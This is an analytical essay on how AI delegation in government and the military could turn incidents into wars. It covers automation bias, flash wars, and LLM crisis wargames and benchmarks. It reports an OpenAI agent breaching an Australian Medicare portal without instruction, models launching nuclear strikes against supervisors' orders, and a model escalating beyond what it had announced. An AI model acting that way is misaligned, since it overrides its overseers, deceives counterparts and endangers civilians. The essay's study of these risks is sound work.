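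In April 2026, the UAE announced a plan to move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government introduced its first four agents in May, and in June it gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to build their own. Early uses included tax audits and procurement. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI* describes a later part of the programme, which extends AI to policymaking under the principle "human leads, AI enables". That principle is hard to reconcile with autonomous decision-making, and the published descriptions don't make clear which of an agent's decisions need a person's approval.

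| Use | What the system does | What a person approves | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| American targeting software | Proposes targets and plans | The strike | A wrong proposal, until the strike |
| Drones with automatic final guidance | Steer to the target | The choice of target | Nothing after the link fails |
| American early warning | Detects and tracks launches | Whether it is an attack, and the response | A false alarm, until someone responds |
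| Diella, in its first weeks | Answered questions on a website | All contract awards | An award, by cancelling the contract |
| UAE lawmaking plan | Drafts laws and suggests changes | The law | The law, by amending or repealing it |
| UAE government agents | Carry out administrative tasks | Unclear | Most mistakes, by appeal or refund |

To start a war by itself, an AI system would need a wide-ranging task, access to weapons that could reach another country, and permission to use them without human approval. No system in the table has all three. Targeting software covers a whole war but has no permission to fire. A drone may finish an attack without human help, but it has only one target. An air-defence battery in automatic mode can fire first, but only at what comes within range. The battery could cause a possibly very serious incident, but people would still decide whether to go to war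 over it.

AI is kept from making military decisions alone partly by technical limits and partly by government policy, which can change quickly. If software already proposes a target, chooses the aircraft to attack it and writes the order, a government could stop requiring an officer's approval just by changing the rules. Building a system that could be trusted with that power would be much harder, but a frightened government might not wait for one.

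### Why delegation grows

Speed is the most obvious reason to delegate. A crew defending a ship against a missile may have seconds to respond, so a battery that needs a person's approval could fire too late. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI could also make targeting too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). When either side decides faster, the other also has less time to respond. But speed is a much better reason to delegate shooting down missiles than starting a war, which leaders can usually take days to consider.

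The number of decisions can lead a state to hand them to AI even when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose the northern system proposes 3,000 actions a day and ten officers review them in eight-hour shifts, so each proposal gets 96 seconds. If the system improves and proposes 30,000, each gets less than ten. The North could hire more officers, but it would lose much of the saving that led it to buy the system. It is more likely to let the system carry out routine proposals and send only the unusual ones to a person, and the system would then decide which ones were unusual.

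A government may also hand decisions to AI because it fears that its rivals will do so first. If it keeps people in charge, it could be slower than a rival that doesn't, and it may not learn how far that rival has automated until they are at war. Governments can also delegate for prestige, without any military threat. The UAE wants to be the first government to use AI agents on a large scale, and it will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt them. A minister who keeps a person in charge of a difficult decision may therefore get a worse assessment than one who automates it.

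People can also come to approve an automated system's recommendations out of habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such recommendations even when there is evidence against them. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

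The habit can grow even among careful officers, and grows faster as the system improves. Suppose an officer spots 90% of the bad proposals but also objects to 5% of the good ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposals, using made-up error rates.

| Bad proposals | Bad ones the officer spots | Good ones the officer rejects | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
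| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

With the poor system, two in three of the officer's objections are right, so the officer has good reason to speak up. With the better one, fewer than one in six are right. The officer learns that the system is usually right when they disagree, and superiors conclude that the officer wastes time. If the officer stops objecting, all ten bad proposals go through instead of one. That may be acceptable when a mistake means a wasted patrol, but one of the ten could be a strike on another country's radar.

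### Risking extinction to avoid defeat

Fear of a rival could lead even reasonable leaders to accept a terrible risk. In one example from the literature on AI risk, military leaders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they make their weapons more autonomous, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. They might prefer the 10% risk, even if it is a risk of human extinction.

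Suppose leaders value victory at 1, extinction at 0 and defeat at *d*. If they automate, they have a 10% chance of losing control, which kills everyone, and otherwise they win. If they hold back, they have a 1% chance of winning and otherwise they are defeated. Automating is then worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 0.01 + 0.99*d*, so automating is the better choice whenever *d* is below about 0.9. Leaders would therefore take the risk even if they thought life after defeat would be 85% as good as life after victory.

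The example assumes that war is certain. If peace is possible, holding back has no downside while peace lasts, but an automated force might escape control even in peacetime. Suppose defeat is worth 0.5. Holding back is then better if the chance of war is below about 20%. Even leaders who considered defeat as bad as extinction would hold back if they put the chance of war below 10%. The example also leaves out deals, which even a side that is almost sure to lose can usually offer.

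The rival's choice matters too, because its automation may be why defeat is so likely. Suppose the North and the South are equally strong, so each has an even chance of winning if both automate or neither does. If only one automates, it wins 99% of the time. Each automated force has its own 10% chance of killing everyone, and defeat is again worth 0.5. The table shows the value of each outcome if war is certain, with the North's value listed first.

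| | South holds back | South automates |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.90 |
| North automates | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.61, 0.61 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides automate. Neither is more likely to win than if both had held back, but there is a 19% chance that everyone dies. Holding back alone would not make the North safe, because the South's force could still kill people in the North.

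If defeat is worth 0.9 instead, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other side does. The threshold is about 0.8. Most citizens of the North would probably value life without the strait well above that. A ruler who expected to lose power after a defeat, and perhaps to die, might value defeat at close to zero. The gamble may therefore look much better to the people who decide than to the people who share the risk, including everyone in countries outside the dispute.

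Leaders may also face this choice repeatedly, as each new system offers a little more speed for a little more risk. Five independent gambles, each with a 10% chance of extinction, carry a combined chance of 41%. Real upgrades would presumably be much less dangerous than that, but leaders who considered each one separately could still accept a total risk they would have rejected at the start.

### What holds delegation back

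An army that gambles on a system it might lose control of may also lose to its enemy, because an unreliable system can be a poor weapon even before it escapes control. An enemy that learns how the system classifies targets can build decoys, and a system that fires on its own side's aircraft is worse than none. Commanders are responsible for the results, so they have strong reasons to test such systems hard and to keep the power to overrule them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who fought with an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. People also make lethal mistakes, as the title indicates, so the case for human control can't rest on accuracy alone.

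Companies and legislators have also resisted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to them, citing their possible use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped it from doing business with the government and its contractors, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. The June memorandum then directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A company's refusal can therefore slow delegation only until the government has another supplier it likes as much. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*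 (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

Leaders rarely give up power willingly, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that governments will hand over control. Rama gave an AI system the title of minister but kept the authority. The UAE's rulers assess their ministers on how fast they adopt AI, but have not offered to be replaced by it themselves. The American memorandum speeds up adoption while keeping accountability in the chain of command. A president or general secretary has even less reason to let a machine decide whether to go to war.

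The same love of power could encourage delegation further down. Officials leak, officers refuse orders and generals sometimes stage coups, so a ruler who distrusts them might prefer a machine that obeys. Such a ruler could replace much of the government and the army with AI and keep formal control by signing every important order, but fewer people would be left who could notice a mistake in those orders or refuse to carry them out.

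## How automated systems could turn an incident into a war

A flash war is a war that automated systems start or widen faster than humans can intervene. When a government has few people left to question an order, a wrong sensor reading can have serious effects before anyone doubts it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, explained flash wars to 80,000 Hours by comparing them to stock trading, where prices sometimes collapse and people can't step in within milliseconds. No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from financial markets, Cold War false alarms and surveys about hypothetical threats.

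### One incident, step by step

Suppose one night a northern reconnaissance drone loses its radio link over the strait. As designed, it takes the shortest route home, which crosses a southern island with a radar station. The times in the table are made up.

| Step | What happens | Who could stop it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Southern radar detects a small object heading for the station | An operator who checks another sensor | 90 seconds |
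| Classification | The southern system puts the chance of an attack at 80% | An analyst who asks why the North would send a single drone | 80 seconds |
| Recommended response | The system proposes shooting down the drone and jamming the radio links of others nearby | The officer who has to approve it | 60 seconds |
| Action | A battery fires and the jammer comes on | Nobody can recall the missile, but an officer could turn off the jammer | A few minutes |
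| The rival's reading | The northern system loses contact with 40 more drones, concludes that an attack has begun, and proposes destroying the jammer | A northern officer who knows why the first drone went off course | 60 seconds, before more drones crash |

Neither system has malfunctioned. Only the North knows that its drone lost its link, and only the South knows that it meant the jamming as a precaution. A phone call between the two headquarters could clear up the misunderstanding, but it might take ten minutes to arrange.

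An officer's approval may not help much, because the officers on both sides would have less than a minute to decide. According to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, psychologists have found that people who think for so short a time tend to overlook contradictory information, suppress doubt and invent intentions.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes two ways automation could cause unintended escalation. Systems at the front, such as border patrols, might fire on each other by accident, or a system at headquarters might wrongly warn that an attack is imminent. The mistake at headquarters could do more damage, because it would change how every unit interpreted the next event. An AI system would not have to decide to start a war in either case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes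 the same point, and attributes the danger to interactions among automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

### How an exchange grows

How far an incident escalates depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. As an illustration, suppose each side responds to the other's last move in a fixed ratio, so that a side with a ratio of 1.2 hits back 20% harder than it was hit. If the other side's ratio is 1.1, each round of one move per side multiplies the level of hostility by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. Ten rounds multiply it by 1.32^10, or about 16.

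| South's ratio | North's ratio | Hostility after ten exchanges, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 16 times |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 times |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.66 times |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 times |

Hostility grows if the product is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. One side can therefore calm the exchange by itself, as the North does in the third row. But two sides that want only to get even can still escalate. If each overestimates the harm it has suffered by 10%, both ratios are 1.1, and hostility grows almost sevenfold.

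Foreign ministries might take ten days to make ten exchanges. After three days, hostility in the first row would be 2.3 times its original level, and ministers would have had three nights to think. Machines might make one exchange a minute. If ministers needed half an hour to gather, the machines would have made 30 exchanges by then, and hostility in the model would be about 4,000 times its original level. In practice, both sides would have run out of weapons they could fire that quickly. But speed is dangerous only when the product is above 1. Two systems with ratios of 0.9 would calm the same dispute in ten minutes instead of ten days.

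Fixed ratios are unrealistic because leaders may respond more weakly as the stakes rise, out of fear of the next step. A machine will do so only if its training or programming leads it to. Researchers have begun to study how language models behave in simulated crises, but nobody has published such ratios for real military systems.

Governments might also choose high ratios deliberately. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaders try to look tough in negotiations by tightening their defence policies and programming them directly into their drones. The policies cover little at first, but they make the drones respond too forcefully. Each response crosses another of the rival's red lines and triggers a stronger one, until a global war kills almost everyone. The early steps are plausible, since a tougher rule has no immediate downside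 for the leader who announces it. The scenario doesn't explain how fighting between drones would kill most of humanity.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. The crash briefly erased almost $1 trillion, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which treats it as a precedent for the damage interacting algorithms can do.

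According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a day when traders were nervous. The contracts were tied to the main American share index and worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when other traders bought and sold more, even if they were only passing contracts back and forth. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, by which time offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

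The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling into the rising market for several more minutes. So the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, without anyone having to find or fix the cause.

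Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fastest automated traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. This supports the idea of a flash war because it suggests that programs can contribute to a disaster while behaving as usual.

Despite the five-second pause, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through in the same 20 minutes at prices at least 60% away from those at the start. Market-wide halts had existed since 1988, but the fall was too small to trigger them, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* explains. Regulators later lowered the first threshold from a 10% fall to 7%. Under the rules in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7% or 13% now stops all trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Trading in a single share also stops for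 five minutes if its price moves too far and stays there for 15 seconds.

Armed forces would find these halts hard to copy. An exchange can impose a pause because every order passes through its computers, but nobody has that control over two opposing armies, and a side that paused alone could lose weapons while it waited. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, which helps to end a crash, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards, whereas the damage from a missile strike can't be reversed.

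### Automatic retaliation and the 1983 false alarm

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system that Russia inherited, also known as "Dead Hand", was only partly automatic. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership was still active. An inactive link was taken to mean that the leaders were dead, and the system then passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker.

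Perimeter was less prone to false alarms than a system that fires on a radar warning, because it relied on detecting nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar track. It may also have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who are sure that someone will retaliate after their deaths can wait to see whether a warning is real. In 2019, the American writers Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own AI-based automated response because new weapons leave so little time to react. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states whose position is getting worse.

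The best-known case of a person overruling a machine also comes from the Soviet Union. On 26 September 1983, its early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The rules required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors, according to Rodriguez. Petrov decided that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate immediately. But those leaders might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can know how close the incident came to causing a war.

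Five missiles would have been a strange way to start a nuclear war, and a simple calculation also supports Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the system never misses an attack. Only about one alarm in 11 is then real. If a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. A system that did not take political conditions into account would treat the two alarms alike. One that did would become more likely to fire after every hostile exchange, and so would a person. Escalation therefore makes a false alarm more dangerous even if the sensors work as well as before.

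Engineers could program some of Petrov's doubts into a machine, for instance by making it treat a warning of only a few missiles as suspect. But they would have to think of each doubt in advance, and there is little data on nuclear war for a system to learn from. The data can also be biased. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected information that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a second scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

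### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might automate retaliation to win a dispute. It is hard to convincingly threaten a nuclear power with nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal. An automated system would not hold back for that reason unless someone had programmed it to. Giving it the decision makes the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of Chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

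In three survey experiments in Britain, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such threats work. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had given NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. They then read that Russia had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions President Putin would make the final decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

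| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Is Russia more likely to carry out the threat? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Are people less willing to defy it? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Is an accidental launch more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

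Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first survey, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Only the first survey specified that a computer would make the final decision, which may be why automation had less effect on the public in 2024.

Automation made the politicians less willing to defy the threat, but, puzzlingly, it didn't make them think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a new technology that nobody can reason with, or thought backing down would be easier to justify. The description of the automated threat also included confirmation from British and American intelligence that the system was on. A real government might have no such confirmation, and the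 threat wouldn't deter a government that didn't believe the system was on.

A 9-point increase in the chance that NATO gives in would be a poor reason for Russia's leader to give up control. Suppose the leader values winning the dispute at 1, backing down at 0 and nuclear war at −20. If NATO gives in half the time and the leader otherwise backs down, a threat under human control is worth 0.5. If automation raises the chance that NATO gives in to 59% but starts a nuclear war the other 41% of the time, the threat is worth about −7.6. Automation would be the better choice only if NATO gave in at least 98% of the time, and that ignores the risk of accidents. A leader might still choose it after overestimating the chance of success, or because defeat would mean losing power. If both sides in a dispute automated their threats, neither could back down.

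### The breach of an Australian government portal

An AI agent has already broken into a website in another country without anyone ordering it to. The agent, which OpenAI was running internally, entered a site for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another Australian institute, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

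OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. His government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

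This incident was far from starting a war, because the agent was looking for statistics, Australia and the United States are allies, and the breach was over by the time the Australian government knew about it. If the South instead found a northern company's agent inside its air-defence network during a crisis, the North could truthfully say that it had ordered no attack, but the South would have little reason to believe it. By then, an automated cyber defence might already have struck back. The Australian case also suggests that the North might not know what the company's agent had done, so even an honest answer over a hotline could be wrong.

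### Calmer machines and slower procedures

Machines might still handle such incidents better than people. They don't panic, get tired or worry about looking weak, and they can compare more evidence in a minute than an officer can in a day. People are not reliably cautious. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which officers, officials and academics could secretly exploit a weakness in a rival's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Better early warning could also give leaders more time to think.

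Rendall and colleagues accept that delegation could make decisions more rational, but doubt it would do so reliably. AI progresses unevenly, so a system might be excellent at tracking missiles and still miss something that people grasp intuitively. In the Cuban missile crisis, a system built to assume the other side was perfectly rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also deceive an automated system. These seem good reasons to keep people involved, though they apply less to a system that only advises, if its users are willing to disagree with it.

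*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. It also warns that training individuals isn't enough if an army's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy justifies.

Armies can also build delays into the system. The South could require a second sensor to confirm any attack, or let its batteries shoot down drones automatically but require a general's approval to strike anything on northern territory. It could also cap its responses at 80% of the damage it had suffered, which would make the exchange shrink even if the North's ratio were 1.2. But if the North knew about the cap, it might make many small attacks, each of which would do more damage to the South than the North would suffer in return. Responding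 in full after a delay would avoid this problem. Whether the South could safely wait would depend on how much of its force would survive the first attack.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that dozens of countries have for years defended their warships with guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically. As far as anyone knows, none of these guns has started a war, but they have a short range and a narrow task, so their record is weaker evidence about systems that could choose targets in another country. Maas and colleagues think autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to kill a million people or more in the near term, and consider AI used in or around nuclear forces a much larger danger.

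A general war also takes longer to start than an exchange of fire. Jammers, cyber weapons and air defences can act in seconds, but armies and fleets need days to move, which would give leaders time to stop. Nuclear missiles can cross the world in about half an hour, but people still decide whether to launch them. Leaders might not want to stop, however, because by the time they met, some of their soldiers might be dead, and each government would have a detailed record from its own system that appeared to show the other side had attacked first.

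## Experiments in which language models play rival states

Researchers have studied how language models handle a crisis by having them play the leaders of rival states. The models often escalated, and in one tournament they often turned to nuclear weapons. But their choices depended heavily on the rules of the game, the country they were playing and the wording of the question. Because the researchers supplied the conflict in every experiment, the results suggest how AI systems might behave once a conflict exists, but can't show whether such systems would come to have contradictory goals.

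### Early wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, lead invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and tended to get into arms races. According to the summary by Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, nuclear use was rare and peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

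A language model also acted as referee in that experiment, working out the consequences of each move. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) warns about open-ended games of this kind, because a model's words determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the referee rules that an ambiguous troop movement is an attack, even calm players may end up at war.

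Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. Those strikes show disobedience more than escalation, and they would worry a government even if it had no rival.

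### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne built a longer contest for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and a leader described in the instructions as unpredictable.

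On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would really do, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored how escalatory each action was on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions.

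The game also included accidents. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a move one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached a given level. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against a copy of itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
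|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signal or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to strike cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but a signal could be as mild as an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, so this is not a rate of nuclear use. Payne separately reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, apparently counting a game if either side reached that level. This second figure may also be somewhat too high, because it includes every action from a tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher actions are threats against cities that a model could make without firing anything.

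All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's training may have kept it from choosing the last step. Such restraint would give only limited protection, because the final warning was one step below all-out war and the smallest possible accident was enough to cause it. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

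No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the game prompted models to consider doing so. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In the earlier example of the strait, it would be as if the North never mentioned that its drone had lost its radio link.

No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, though eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, starting with a symbolic gesture. The most accommodating move any model made was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Threats also rarely made opponents back down. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

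Trust can fail when a player's actions stop matching its announcements. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once it escalated to the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced. Opponents who had learned to rely on its word were therefore least prepared when the stakes were highest.

Credible threats did not reliably keep the peace. Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible, and their game ended after seven turns, when one threatened the other's cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but neither went beyond a nuclear signal in 40 turns. The comparison is loose because the games used different scenarios, but it suggests that making AI systems' commitments credible would help only if the systems committed to restraint.

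### Deadlines and the rules of the game

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of the highest levels it reached was 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline, which is between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline.

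This change is unlikely to be due to luck, even in such a small tournament. GPT-5.2 reached that level in nine of its 14 games, including all eight with deadlines. Nine games picked at random from the 14 would include all eight deadline games only about 0.3% of the time. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's rate of tactical use, about 35% to 87%, includes the rates for both Claude and Gemini.

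The deadline may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. In one scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the nation's independence, and the instructions included the phrase "all options must be considered". All three cases of all-out war occurred in these two scenarios. A model that follows instructions closely might have escalated in them even without a deadline.

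A third scenario comes closest to a war between AI systems over resources. Two powers compete for the last accessible deposits of minerals needed for advanced technology and weapons. The mining permits expire after 15 turns, and the side that controls more territory at that point gets everything. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", carried out a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude had predicted a large conventional attack. In another game, Gemini threatened to launch its whole arsenal at the other side's population centres.

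The winner-takes-all rule in this story removed the bargaining range, because the players could not share the deposits or pay each other. Any player not ahead at the end lost everything.

The scoring in every game also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A side that conceded while its opponent attacked almost always lost territory immediately and got nothing in return. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not deduct anything for deaths or destroyed cities. One side gained only the territory that the other lost, whereas in the earlier examples of the strait, both sides always lost something in a war.

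This makes the absence of concessions less surprising, and a human player who wanted to win might also have avoided them. But nothing required the models to play only to win. No model surrendered a fictional province to avoid a nuclear strike, although one that gave great weight to human life could have done so.

### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Each scenario has versions that vary the country and the wording, and eight models answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

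Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, so differences between models can't fully explain why the results are so far apart. Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues count single decisions, while Payne counts whole games, each with many decisions. A player with an independent 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would have a 36% chance of at least one use over 22 turns, about the average length of Payne's open-ended games. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only one of six such games, which fits the benchmark quite well.

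The games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average, and the same calculation gives a 20% chance of nuclear use. GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use in all of these games, so the real disagreement between the two studies is about them.

Alarming language alone probably doesn't explain what happened in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some of their benchmark's scenarios, describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use by only about 4 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest increase, at about 8 points. But Payne's games also had a running score, a final turn and a live opponent that had been escalating for several rounds, all of which the benchmark lacked. Any of these could explain the difference.

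The benchmark did not let a model ask for more information, consult an ally or make a conditional offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time and often proposed a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The study also had no human answers for comparison.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who consulted such a system once could not know whether it would give the same advice if asked again. However, the most consistent model in these scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

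### The country, the language and the wording

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the alarming sentences did. In the benchmark, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because some of it may reflect real policy. For example, a quarter of the answers they reviewed from models advising China mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

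An informal test of more recent models is harder to explain this way. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) presented models with a scenario in which an enemy was about to fire on a city and kill 1,000 civilians. The only way to stop the attack was to destroy a missile battery in a crowded district, killing 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the civilians near the battery were American, in 21 of 32 when they came from a fictional country, and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, and in none when it led China against the United States.

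This was one commentator's experiment with a single short dilemma. The pattern did not appear in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and was weaker in the smaller Haiku 5.5. In a military system, however, it would be a failure of intent alignment. If the North and the South both bought the same model, the northern copy might fire to protect a northern city while the southern copy let a southern city be hit. The South's government might discover this only during a war, and a routine update could remove the pattern or introduce a new one.

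The language in which a model reasons can also affect its choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest between two fictional nations for a resource called "oranium", in which only one side has nuclear weapons. Nine models read the same history of nine rounds and chose how much pressure to apply in the tenth. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two states that used the same model in different languages could therefore have systems with very different thresholds for nuclear use.

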